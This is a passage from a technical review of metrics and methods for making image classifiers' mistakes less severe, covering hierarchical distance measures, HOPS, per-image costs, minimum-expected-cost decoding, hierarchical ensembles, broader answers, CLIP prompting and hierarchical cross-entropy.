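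The published averages suggest that this is only part of the explanation, though. In Bertinetto and colleagues' test on iNaturalist-19, one soft-label network made about 115 more mistakes per 1,000 images than plain cross-entropy, but the total height of its mistakes was only about 90 higher. Every mistake has a height of at least 1, so the extra mistakes alone would have added at least 115. Some images must therefore have received milder wrong answers than under cross-entropy, or correct ones. The soft-label network still had a worse AHD@1 (1.16 against 1.07) and a higher error rate (55.54% against 44.04%).

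AHD@1 has its own weakness: it depends heavily on accuracy. When Bertinetto and colleagues plotted it against the error rate for many networks, the points lay almost on a straight line. It also counts many mild mistakes the same as fewer severe ones. A network with 100 mistakes of height 3 has the same total as one with 60 mistakes of height 5. Which network is better depends on the consequences of the mistakes, which neither AHD@1 nor accuracy measures.

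### The order of the guesses

Sani and Anand criticise AHD@k because it ignores the order of the top k classes. Suppose a network classifies a photo of a beagle and ranks "beagle" first, "basset hound" second and "cat" third. The heights are 0, 1 and 2, so AHD@3 is 1. If it ranks "cat" first and "beagle" third, AHD@3 is still 1, although the top prediction is now wrong.

They demonstrated this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. For each test picture, they worked out the ideal top 20 classes according to the tree, then reversed the list. This reduces accuracy from 100% to zero but leaves AHD@20 at 2.06. Even a perfect network can't get below 2.06, because 19 of any 20 classes must be wrong.

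This is an extreme case, and anyone who also looked at AHD@1 would notice the difference. Given AHD@k for every k, readers could even calculate the average height at each position k, which is k × AHD@k − (k − 1) × AHD@(k − 1). But researchers often report only k = 1, 5 and 20, which leaves out much of the information about the order in between. In one of Sani and Anand's comparisons of real networks, the share of pictures with a correctly ordered top 20 rose from about 64.4% to 73.5%, while AHD@20 improved by only 0.01.

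As a replacement, they propose the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score (HOPS), which compares the network's ranking of all the classes with the ranking that the tree implies. HOPS first groups the classes by their LCA height from the true class. The true class is group 0, its nearest relatives are group 1, and so on, skipping any height that has no classes. The ideal ranking lists the groups in numerical order, and any order within a group is equally good.

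Let zⱼ be the group that belongs at position j, and ẑⱼ the group of the class that the network actually put there. HOPS adds up the differences, with a weight ηⱼ for each position, and compares the sum with that of the worst possible ranking:

s = Σⱼ ηⱼ |zⱼ − ẑⱼ|

HOPS = 1 − s / s_max

The weight is 1 at the top position and halves from the start of one group to the start of the next, falling in equal steps in between. The worst ranking, which gives s_max, is the ideal ranking reversed. The ideal ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

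The paper's supplement has an example with 17 classes. The network gets the top answer right but puts the next nine classes in reverse order:

| Positions | Ideal group | Groups in the network's ranking | Weights | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.33 | 2.50 |
| 5–6 | 2 | 3, 2 | 0.25, 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 7–13 | 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.13 falling to 0.07 | 0.77 |
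| 14–17 | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.06 falling to 0.04 | 0 |

The differences add up to 3.52. A fully reversed ranking gives 8.99, so HOPS is 1 − 3.52/8.99 = 0.61. AHD@10 is 1.9 for both this ranking and the ideal one.

HOPS assumes that the tree's order is correct and treats every step from one group to the next as equal, however many levels of the tree lie between them. The halving weights are a design choice, and Sani and Anand do not derive them from human judgements or the consequences of mistakes.

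More importantly, HOPS combines the network's answer with its ranking of the classes it didn't choose. Suppose a network ranks the same 17 classes perfectly, except that it swaps the true class with the one in second place. Its answer is wrong, but s is only 1.5 and HOPS is 0.83, higher than the 0.61 for the network in the table, whose answer was right. Sani and Anand present HOPS as a way to avoid reporting several metrics, but a user who sees only the top answer would prefer the network with the lower score.

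HOPS@k, the version limited to the top k positions, can differ from accuracy even more. A ranking scores zero if it is at least as bad as the ideal top k in reverse order, even if its top answer is correct. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with plain cross-entropy classified 77.77% of the images correctly but had a HOPS@5 of only 0.05.

The choice of metric also affects how the authors' own network, Hier-COS, compares with an earlier network called HAFrame. On tieredImageNet-H, Hier-COS scored higher on HOPS (0.94 against 0.87), but its accuracy was lower (72.22% against 73.70%) and its AHD@1 was slightly worse (1.86 against 1.82). Hier-COS ranks the classes in an order closer to the tree's, which could be useful for searching a photo collection. For a system that acts on one answer, HAFrame did slightly better on this test.

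### Costs for individual images

All these measures assign the same cost to every mistake between a given pair of classes, however clear or blurred the picture. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) therefore gives each image its own cost, for tasks with only two possible answers, such as whether a turkey has a visible injury.

Their measure, normalized excess cost (NEC), is the cost of the misclassified images as a share of the cost of all images. If cᵢ is the cost of getting image i wrong:

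NEC = (sum of cᵢ over the misclassified images) / (sum of cᵢ over all images)

If every image has the same cost, NEC equals the error rate. One way to set the costs is to have several people label each image and measure how much they agree. With Y votes for "yes" and V votes for "no", the cost is the absolute value of ln((Y + 1)/(V + 1)). A vote of ten to zero gives a cost of 2.40, while a vote of six to four gives 0.34.

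Suppose annotators agree unanimously on 80 of 100 images and split six to four on the other 20. A classifier that misclassifies one clear image and four ambiguous ones has an error rate of 5% but an NEC of 1.9%. If all five mistakes were on clear images, its NEC would be 6.0%.

Kang and Mussmann found a similar gap in real data. A classifier for toxic online comments had an error rate of 5.3% and an NEC of 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that people also disagreed about. The gap was smaller for pictures. A network for detecting injured turkeys in barn camera pictures had an error rate of 4.8% and an NEC of 2.3%. For another that distinguished wild from cultivated plants, the figures were 11.1% and 9.3%. The plant costs came from a language model's confidence ratings, which are weaker evidence than human votes. For the comments and the turkey pictures, costs based on such ratings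 correlated only weakly to moderately with costs based on human votes.

NEC usually ranks classifiers in nearly the same order as the error rate does, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98 across Kang and Mussmann's experiments. Its value also depends on the formula that turns votes into costs, so an NEC figure is hard to interpret without knowing that formula. With a formula based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes are split, the comment classifier's NEC dropped from 1.76% to 0.86%, although its answers were the same.

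A larger problem is assuming that mistakes matter less when people disagree. Disagreement is a reasonable guide to whether a mistake is understandable, but a poor guide to how much harm it does. Doctors may disagree about a faint shadow on a scan because early cancers are hard to see, and missing one could be fatal. Kang and Mussmann also warn that annotators may disagree more about groups they know little about. Treating mistakes in those cases as minor would hide a classifier's failures on the people it already serves worst.

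### Scoring trees with adjustable penalties

Another way to refine severity is to keep the tree but change how much each level counts. In a scoring tree, every link has a weight, and the weights on each path from the root to a bottom-level class add up to one. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, compare the path to the true class with the path to the predicted class. Their score rewards the links that the paths share and penalises those that lie on only one of them:

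Score = (shared weight − unshared weight + 2) / 3

This formula is simpler for an ordinary classifier, which can only predict bottom-level classes. If the two paths share a weight of w, each has 1 − w left over, so the unshared weight is 2(1 − w) and the score is w. The severity of a mistake is then 1 − w.

Suppose the links from "object" down to "beagle" have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Mistaking a beagle for a basset hound then has a severity of 0.1, for a cat 0.4, and for a fire engine 1. If the weights are reversed, with 0.1 at the top and 0.6 at the bottom, the same mistakes have severities of 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Ten confusions between dog breeds are as bad as one between a dog and a fire engine under the first set of weights, but two are worse under the second. Plain LCA height has no weights to adjust, and neither method can treat missing a person as more severe than a false alarm.

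Lanus and colleagues also allow broad categories as answers. They tested their scores on imaginary classifiers, including a cautious one that tends to answer with a broader category than the label and an aggressive one that tends to answer with a more specific class. Both are exactly right 18% of the time, but which one scores higher depends on the weights the tester chooses. With most of the weight near the bottom of the tree, the cautious classifier scores 0.53 and the aggressive one 0.46. With most of it near the top, the cautious one scores 0.95 and the aggressive one 0.97.

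The researchers also report that one variant of the score can fail badly. It divides each score by the highest score possible for the predicted label, so that a correct broad answer can get the full score. With most of the weight near the bottom of the tree, a classifier that always picks one of the most distant labels scored 0.77 on this variant, while the cautious one scored 0.62. The researchers conclude that scoring trees need careful design. However, their formula doesn't seem to produce this result. The always-wrong classifier predicts only bottom-level classes, for which the highest possible score is 1, so the division should leave its score at the original 0.10. The problem may lie in how they calculated or averaged the scores rather than in the weights. Lanus and colleagues have yet to test the method on real classifiers, and they leave how to choose the weights to future work.

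Some researchers prefer to count every link equally rather than choose weights, as *InformedXRD* (2026) does for classifiers that identify the symmetry of crystals from X-ray measurements. The resulting scores are whole numbers that are easy to check and don't depend on anyone's opinion of severity. Equal weighting is sensible in crystallography, where the links stand for definite relationships between symmetry groups. With WordNet, however, equal weights still imply a judgement about severity, which comes from how lexicographers happened to divide up a subject.

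### What to report

Researchers who claim to make mistakes milder should report at least accuracy, either AHD@1 or total expected cost, a histogram of severities, and calibration. Accuracy is needed because mistake severity can improve even when the network makes more mistakes. Readers can interpret AHD@1 only if they have the tree used to compute it, and expected cost only if they have the cost matrix and the class shares.

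The histogram should give the number of mistakes at each height per 1,000 test images. Percentages of all mistakes would have the same problem as mistake severity. In the earlier table, height-5 mistakes make up 20% of A's mistakes but 13% of B's, although both networks make 20 of them. Where a cost matrix is available, the histogram should show costs instead of heights, so that rare mistakes with very high costs are visible.

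Counts of rare mistakes also need error bars. If a network makes 20 severe mistakes on a test set, its average over many similar test sets could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31. Training the network several times is a further check. Sani and Anand trained each network with five random seeds, whereas Bertinetto et al. and Karthik et al. averaged results over five checkpoints near the best point of a single training run. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, so the error bars in those two studies probably understate how much the results would vary between runs.

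Studies should report calibration because training for milder mistakes can distort a network's probabilities. On tieredImageNet-H, Karthik and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.61% for plain cross-entropy and 57.16% for a network trained with widely spread soft labels. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number chosen on separate images, reduced the soft-label network's ECE to 11.12%, still about seven times that of cross-entropy. Since ECE usually covers only the class a network ranks first, a study of dangerous mistakes should also check the probabilities for the dangerous classes, even when the network ranks them low.

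## Reducing severity without retraining the network

The easiest way to make a trained network's mistakes less severe is to change how a program chooses an answer from the network's probabilities, without retraining the network. People can do this even with a network that someone else trained, and if some mistakes become more or less serious, they only need to edit the cost matrix.

### The minimum-expected-cost rule

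Let pᵢ be the probability that the network gives to class i. A program that answers j pays Cᵢⱼ, the matching entry in the cost matrix, with probability pᵢ, so the expected cost of answering j is:

R(j) = Σᵢ pᵢ Cᵢⱼ

The minimum-expected-cost rule, also called conditional risk minimization or CRM, picks the class with the lowest expected cost R(j). If the probabilities are right, no other rule has a lower average cost, because this one minimizes the expected cost for every image. If every mistake costs 1, R(j) is 1 − pⱼ, and the rule picks the most probable class as usual.

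Suppose a driverless car's network gives "tree" a probability of 0.60, "lamppost" 0.25 and "person" 0.15. The severity is 100 for missing a person, 5 for wrongly predicting "person", and 1 for confusing a tree with a lamppost.

| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| "Tree" | 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 100 = 15.25 |
| "Lamppost" | 0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 100 = 15.60 |
| "Person" | 0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.25 |

The rule selects "person", although "tree" is four times as probable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

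With only two classes, the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability of a person, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing someone. Answering "person" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and answering "no person" has an expected cost of pM. "Person" is therefore at least as good whenever (1 − p)F ≤ pM, which rearranges to:

p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a needless stop costs 5 and a missed one costs 100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Elkan derived a more general formula that also allows correct answers to have costs. A car that follows this rule will often brake unnecessarily, since 19 out of 20 stops are false alarms among pictures with a calibrated probability of 5%. The rule lowers the total cost even though it reduces accuracy.

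Changing the mix of training pictures can also move the threshold. Elkan proved that moving it from 50% to 4.8% requires multiplying the number of pictures without people by 5/100. But he argued that this rebalancing has little effect on two standard kinds of classifier, Bayesian methods and decision trees. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. His argument about rebalancing doesn't cover neural networks, but applying costs afterwards is convenient for them too.

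### Why tree costs rarely change the answer

Karthik and colleagues applied the rule to image classifiers, using LCA heights as costs. They proved that the rule cannot change the top answer if that answer's probability is above 0.5, whatever the shape of the tree.

The proof works for any costs that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, Cₐ꜀ ≤ Cₐᵦ + Cᵦ꜀ for any three classes a, b and c. LCA heights are symmetric, and they obey the triangle inequality because the two largest pairwise heights among any three classes are equal.

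Let i be the class with a probability above 0.5 and j any other class. The difference between their expected costs is:

R(j) − R(i) = pᵢCᵢⱼ + Σₖ pₖ(Cₖⱼ − Cₖᵢ), with k running over every class except i

By the triangle inequality, Cₖᵢ is at most Cₖⱼ + Cⱼᵢ, so each bracket is at least −Cⱼᵢ. By symmetry, that equals −Cᵢⱼ. The probabilities in the sum add up to 1 − pᵢ, which gives:

R(j) − R(i) ≥ pᵢCᵢⱼ − (1 − pᵢ)Cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)Cᵢⱼ

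The right-hand side is positive when pᵢ is above 0.5, so every other answer has a higher expected cost than i.

The driving costs obey the triangle inequality but aren't symmetric, so the proof fails at the step that replaces Cⱼᵢ with Cᵢⱼ. Without that step, i is certain to beat j only if pᵢ exceeds Cⱼᵢ / (Cᵢⱼ + Cⱼᵢ). For "tree" against "person", this threshold is 100/105, or about 0.95. The probability of "tree" was only 0.60, so "person" could win.

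The theorem can also fail for symmetric costs that violate the triangle inequality. Suppose a program reads digits on cheques, and the cost of a mistake is the square of the difference between its answer and the true digit. If the program gives "1" a probability of 0.51 and "3" a probability of 0.49, answering "1" has an expected cost of 0.49 × 4 = 1.96. Answering "2" has an expected cost of only 1, although the program gives "2" a probability of 0.

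With tree costs, the rule can change the top answer only when no class has a probability above 0.5. For the small tree from earlier, suppose the network gives "bicycle" 0.40, "beagle" 0.30, "basset hound" 0.25 and "cat" 0.05. The expected height is 1.80 for "bicycle" and 1.55 for "beagle", so the rule changes the answer from "bicycle" to "beagle". This lowers the chance of being right from 40% to 30%, but also lowers the chance of confusing an animal with a vehicle from 60% to 40%.

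Karthik and colleagues observed that modern networks give their top answer a probability above 0.5 on a large number of test pictures, so we should expect the rule to change few answers. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, give results for a small network, ResNet-18, trained with cross-entropy:

| Test set | Rule | Error rate | Mistake severity | AHD@1 | AHD@5 | AHD@20 |
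|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist-19 | Most probable class | 36.44% | 2.39 | 0.87 | 1.97 | 3.25 |
| iNaturalist-19 | Minimum expected cost | 36.51% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| tieredImageNet-H | Most probable class | 30.64% | 7.07 | 2.17 | 5.70 | 7.25 |
| tieredImageNet-H | Minimum expected cost | 30.56% | 7.01 | 2.14 | 4.93 | 6.11 |

The error rate and AHD@1 hardly change, while AHD@5 falls by a third on iNaturalist-19. The rule can reorder the lower-ranked classes because the theorem constrains only the top one. If the network gives "beagle" 0.70, "fire engine" 0.20, "basset hound" 0.06 and "cat" 0.04, sorting by expected cost moves "fire engine" from second place to fourth. "Basset hound" and "cat" move ahead of it because they are closer to "beagle".

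If the picture shows a beagle, this ranking is better. But there is a 20% chance that it shows a fire engine, and then the right answer has dropped two places. The new ranking would suit someone who wants to see pictures similar to the top answer, but it would be a poor list of alternatives for someone checking whether the top answer is wrong.

An experiment by Karthik and colleagues also suggests caution about the ranking gains. They shuffled the classes at the bottom of the tree so that it no longer made sense, and the rule still greatly reduced AHD@k measured on the shuffled tree. The rule can therefore greatly improve this metric just by following whatever tree the metric uses. Accuracy stayed high, as we would expect from the theorem, whereas networks trained to follow the shuffled tree lost accuracy.

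The rule improves the top answer more when the network is unsure. When Jain and colleagues trained a network on only ten pictures per species, the rule reduced AHD@1 from 2.34 to 2.23 and raised accuracy from 24.79% to 25.17%. These tests all used tree costs, so they provide little evidence of how much the rule would help a car or a hospital if the costs were based on consequences.

### Why the probabilities must be accurate

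Choosing the most probable class only requires the network to rank the right class first, whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.9. The minimum-expected-cost rule multiplies every probability by a cost, so a small error in a small probability can matter a great deal. Suppose the true chance of a person is 10%, but the network estimates 2%. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the car drives on. The expected cost is 10, but it would have been 4.5 if the car had braked.

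Probabilities can also be wrong because classes are more common in the training pictures than where the classifier is used. Elkan shows how to correct for this. If b is the share of people in training and b′ the share in use, one multiplies the odds of a person, p/(1 − p), by:

[b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If a third of the training pictures show people but only 2% of pictures from the road do, a stated 15% probability of a person should be corrected to about 0.7%. This is below the threshold, so the car should drive on after all. The correction assumes that the people in the training pictures look like those on the road, and that the same is true of every other class.

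Poor calibration can make the rule harmful even with tree costs. When Jain and colleagues applied it to a network trained with widely spread soft labels on tieredImageNet-H, the error rate rose from 38.99% to 82.72% and AHD@1 from 2.57 to 6.24. The cause is probably poor calibration, since Karthik and colleagues found a very high calibration error in a network trained the same way. In a network that is right about 61% of the time, such a large error suggests that the stated probabilities are far too low. If the top class rarely reaches a probability of 0.5, the theorem rarely applies, and small probabilities spread over hundreds of unrelated classes can outweigh the right answer.

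Temperature scaling sometimes corrects a network's inaccurate probabilities. For two-class tasks, another option is to try several decision thresholds on separate labelled pictures and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme but tend to be in the right order.

### Adding a second classifier

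Since the rule with tree costs leaves most answers unchanged, improving them further requires new information. Jain and colleagues get it by training a second network to recognise only the parent classes, such as genera instead of species, and call the combination a Hierarchical Ensemble. The original network stays unchanged, but users have to train the second one and run both.

Let qᵢ be the original network's probability for class i, and rᵢ the second network's probability for the parent of class i. The combined probability is:

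sᵢ = qᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼrⱼ

Suppose the original network slightly favours "fire engine", but the second network gives "dog" 0.80 and "vehicle" 0.20:

| Class | Original probability | Parent's probability | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Beagle | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Basset hound | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Bicycle | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

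The answer changes to "beagle". Jain and colleagues proved that the true class's probability cannot fall if the second network ranks that class's parent first, because the divisor, here 0.50, is a weighted average of the parents' probabilities and can't be larger than the highest of them. The answer can still be wrong, since every class with the same parent gets the same boost. If the picture shows a fire engine, the second network has changed a right answer into a serious mistake.

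In their tests, the second network helped more often than it hurt. On iNaturalist-19, with 72 genera as parent classes, the error rate fell from 36.44% to 35.33%, mistake severity from 2.39 to 2.15, and AHD@1 from 0.87 to 0.76. Per 1,000 pictures, the network made about 11 fewer mistakes, and the total height fell by about 110. Avoiding 11 mistakes of average severity would lower the total by only about 27, so most of the gain came from milder mistakes. On tieredImageNet-H, the error rate fell from 30.64% to 29.81% and AHD@1 from 2.17 to 2.07, with more than half of the gain coming from fewer mistakes.

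The method also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points for all nine architectures that Jain and colleagues tried on iNaturalist-19. Adding a third network for the next level up, the family, reduced AHD@1 further, from 0.76 to 0.74. Adding levels above the family did not reduce AHD@1 any more, presumably because they are too broad to narrow down the species much. The kingdom level, for example, has only three classes.

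To check whether the second network was necessary, Jain and colleagues calculated the parents' probabilities by adding up the original network's species probabilities. With these, AHD@5 still fell from 1.97 to 1.44, but the error rate and AHD@1 barely changed. The better top answers must therefore come from the second network. They may not come from its focus on genera, though, since combining two networks often improves accuracy anyway. A pair of ordinary species networks would be a fairer comparison.

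A second network is most useful when detailed labels are scarce. Jain and colleagues trained a species network on ten labelled photographs per species, and a genus network on genus labels for the whole training set. Combining the two networks raised accuracy from 24.79% to 33.33% and nearly halved AHD@1, from 2.34 to 1.22. Genus labels need less expertise than species labels, so this approach could save experts a lot of time.

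In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) avoid the extra computation of a second image network by training two small classifiers that take only the original network's probabilities as input. One predicts whether the answer is wrong, and the other predicts whether the mistake confuses two broad groups, such as cats and dogs. If both predictions are positive, the program switches to the most probable class in the other group.

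In a test on 18,500 pictures of 37 cat and dog breeds, the original network confused cats with dogs 1,843 times. The correction removed about 7.7% of these mistakes, or roughly 140. It also raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.6% and added 0.1 milliseconds of processing per picture. On skin lesions, where the serious mistakes were confusing benign with malignant, it removed 34.1% of them.

The gain for pets is small, perhaps because the added classifiers learned from the network's outputs on its own training pictures, where networks usually make fewer mistakes and give higher probabilities than on new ones. A simpler method would add up the probabilities of all the cat breeds and all the dog breeds, then choose a breed from the more probable species. Comparing the two methods would show how much the added classifiers contribute. The correction also treats calling a malignant lesion benign the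 same as calling a benign one malignant, although the first mistake is usually worse.

### Giving a broader answer, or none

When no single class is probable enough, a program can answer with a broader one. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a network assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three types of malignant tumour. A system that rejects uncertain answers would give no answer. But the three probabilities add up to 0.99, so the program could safely report a malignant tumour, which doctors could act on.

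The minimum-expected-cost rule can also choose broader categories as answers if the cost matrix includes them. A category's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the classes below it in the tree. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* gives the best choice for several kinds of cost. If the cost is the number of links in the tree between the answer and the true class, the best answer is the most specific category with a probability above 0.5.

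To see why, suppose the program moves one step down the tree, from a category to a child with probability p. If the true class lies below the child, the path to the true class gets one link shorter. Otherwise, it gets one link longer. The expected change is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is negative only when p is above 0.5. In the earlier example with "bicycle" at 0.40, "beagle" at 0.30 and "basset hound" at 0.25, the best answer is "dog", with a probability of 0.55. Adding a penalty c for each level of detail makes the program more cautious by raising the threshold to (1 + c)/2.

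Goren and colleagues use a different rule, which they call Climbing. It starts at the most probable class and moves up the tree until it reaches a category whose probability meets a chosen threshold. In this example, with a threshold of 0.5, it would start at "bicycle", move past "vehicle" because that also has a probability of only 0.40, and end at "object", which is a useless answer. An alternative rule, which picks the most specific category anywhere in the tree that meets the threshold, would answer "dog".

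Climbing nevertheless did better overall on 1,115 networks trained on ImageNet. Goren and colleagues measured the average share of wrong answers over the whole range from specific to vague answers. Compared with rejecting uncertain pictures outright, Climbing reduced this share by 14.94% on average, while the alternative reduced it by 6.92%. Raising Climbing's threshold also never turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the program only moves to broader categories that contain its previous answer.

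An answer counts as right here if it is the true class or any category above it, so a program could score 100% by always answering "object". Goren and colleagues therefore also measure how specific the answers are. They call this coverage and define it for each answer as:

Coverage = 1 − log(number of classes in the answer) / log(number of classes in the tree)

A single class scores 1 and the top of the tree scores 0. In the small five-class tree, "dog" contains two classes and scores 0.57.

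To choose the threshold, the user sets a target accuracy and supplies labelled pictures that the network hasn't seen. For each picture, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have produced a right answer. It then sorts these thresholds and, for a target of 95%, takes the value about 95% of the way up the list. With 5,000 labelled pictures, the average gap between the target and the measured accuracy was 0.02 percentage points for targets of 90% and above. Average coverage fell from 0.87 at a target of 90% to 0.76 at 95% and 0.40 at 99%, so answers become much less detailed at the highest targets. The guarantee depends on future pictures resembling the labelled ones, and it can fail when a camera or a location changes.

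Probabilities for broader categories do tend to be better calibrated. When Karthik and colleagues added up a cross-entropy network's probabilities at successively higher levels of the tree, its calibration error fell steadily. A program can therefore rely more on this network's probability for "dog" than on its probability for "beagle".

A broader answer is useful only if it helps someone decide what to do. A self-driving car can't use the answer "organism" to determine whether to brake, because the category includes both trees and people. Grouping classes by the action they require makes more sense for such a system.

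A program can also abstain and pass the picture to a person. The minimum-expected-cost rule treats abstaining as another answer with its own cost. If asking a person costs 3, the program should ask whenever every other answer has an expected cost above 3. In the driving example, the lowest expected cost was 4.25, so asking would be better, but a moving car has no time to ask. It might instead slow down while its cameras take more pictures.

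### Describing the classes better to CLIP

With some networks, the user can change the descriptions of the classes instead of the decision rule. OpenAI trained one such network, CLIP, on pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a text match. To classify a picture, a program compares its list with the list for each class description and picks the class with the most similar list. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled pictures of those classes.

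CLIP's mistakes may already be milder than those of ordinary classifiers. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, Liang and Davis (2025) compared CLIP on ImageNet with vision transformers, a common type of image network, trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels. Their histogram shows that the transformers made more mistakes with an LCA height of 7 or above. Liang and Davis attribute this to CLIP's training on text, which reflects how people relate things. This is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on far more pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

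Liang and Davis tried to make CLIP's mistakes milder still by using the class tree to write better descriptions. They asked a language model how each class differs from its neighbours in the tree, such as how a cleaver looks different from a letter opener. For more distant classes, they asked about a whole category at once, such as how a cleaver differs from power tools. They also asked what each class looks like while naming a category above it, as in "cleaver (a type of knife)". Naming the category helps to avoid misunderstandings, such as when the language model mistook "hay" for the greeting "hey" in early experiments. CLIP then averages all the descriptions of a class into one list of numbers.

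| Method | Accuracy, five data sets | Mistake severity | AHD@1 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Mistake severity | AHD@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with standard descriptions | 76.19% | 2.48 | 0.55 | 76.58% | 5.46 | 1.28 |
| CLIP with minimum-expected-cost rule | 76.21% | 2.44 | 0.54 | 76.46% | 5.39 | 1.27 |
| CLIP with tree-based descriptions | 78.49% | 2.43 | 0.50 | 77.12% | 5.38 | 1.23 |

Averaged over the five data sets, the tree-based descriptions reduced both AHD@1 and the error rate by about 10%, but made the average mistake only 2% milder. Most of the benefit therefore came from making fewer mistakes. When Liang and Davis used only the comparisons with a class's nearest neighbours, the average severity of mistakes fell on two data sets, but accuracy fell sharply. Average severity fell because there were more mild mistakes, as with the soft-label networks.

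The results also depend somewhat on which language model writes the descriptions. The figures in the table use descriptions from GPT-3.5. With descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy on ImageNet was 76.45%, slightly below that of CLIP with its standard descriptions, but AHD@1 was still slightly better at 1.26.

The minimum-expected-cost rule also depends heavily on the scale of the scores. CLIP's raw similarity scores lie between −1 and 1, so with the 998 ImageNet classes that Liang and Davis used, softmax could give any class a probability of at most 0.7%. They followed CLIP's standard code and multiplied the scores by 100 before applying the rule.

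Goren and colleagues found that CLIP is also good at giving broader answers when unsure, but mainly after some further training. Adding a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels improved their measure of wrong answers by 45% on average over zero-shot CLIP. They suspect that the extra layer makes the probabilities more accurate or helps CLIP rank pictures better by certainty.

### Do vision-language models follow class trees?

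Large vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) used about a million multiple-choice questions to test whether these models know, for example, that an anemone fish is a vertebrate. For each picture, they asked a separate question at every level of a tree, such as a bird's order, family, genus and species. The four options came from the same level, and the wrong ones were those that another network had rated most similar to the picture.

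They counted a picture as consistent only if the model answered correctly at every level. These are some of their results:

| Model | Plants: species right | Plants: all levels right | Birds: species right | Birds: all levels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.95% | 35.53% | 87.25% | 81.96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.00% | 32.82% | 75.04% | 66.36% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.59% | 19.22% | 67.57% | 57.27% |
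| BioCLIP2 | 95.26% | 37.91% | 92.94% | 55.80% |

For 27% of the plant pictures, GPT-4o picked the right species but got at least one broader level wrong. BioCLIP2, a version of CLIP specialised in biology, did so for 57%. The test is strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time at each of six levels, independently, would get all six right for only 53% of pictures. But a model that inferred the broader levels from the species would do much better.

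Tan and colleagues attribute the failures of open-source models to the language model rather than the image network. Simple classifiers trained on the internal image data of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could still recover the levels of the tree, but the language models did poorly on text-only questions about the same trees. Tan and colleagues warn against assuming that the same explanation holds for proprietary models. GPT-4o scored 96.85% on the text-only questions about animals but was right at every level for only 42.95% of the animal pictures, so a lack of knowledge about the tree is unlikely to be its main problem.

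None of these models is new, so newer ones may do better. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) still describes large vision-language models as struggling with class trees, but it cites earlier work for this claim.

This kind of inconsistency is different from making severe mistakes, and it is easy to avoid when the tree is fixed, because a program can ask the model only for the species and look up the genus and family in a table. It is harder to avoid when the model can't identify the species. In an ordinary classifier, a category is always at least as probable as any class within it, because its probability is the sum of its classes' probabilities. This isn't guaranteed when a vision-language model answers each question separately, so a program that responds to uncertainty by asking a broader question may get a worse answer.

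## Training losses that take severity into account

The minimum-expected-cost rule applies costs after training, and with tree costs it rarely changes a modern network's top answer. Researchers can also build the costs into the training loss, so that the network learns to make milder mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two such losses, hierarchical cross-entropy and soft labels. Each has one setting that controls the class tree's influence, and each becomes ordinary cross-entropy when that influence is zero.

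### Hierarchical cross-entropy

Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) splits a classification into a series of choices, from the top of the tree to the bottom. Suppose a tree has four classes: "dog" and "cat" are animals, while "car" and "bus" are vehicles. To reach "dog", the network has to choose "animal" over "vehicle" and then "dog" over "cat". The probability of "dog" is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

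p(dog) = p(animal) × p(dog | animal)

A program can calculate both probabilities from the network's usual output. It adds p(dog) and p(cat) to get p(animal), then divides p(dog) by p(animal) to get the probability of "dog" among animals.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, ordinary cross-entropy is a sum of penalties, one for each choice, all with equal weight. HXE multiplies each penalty by a weight that shrinks further down the tree. If c₀ is the top of the tree, c₁ the broadest category below it that contains the true class, and so on down to the class itself, then:

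HXE = −Σₗ λₗ ln p(cₗ | cₗ₋₁), with λₗ = exp(−αl)

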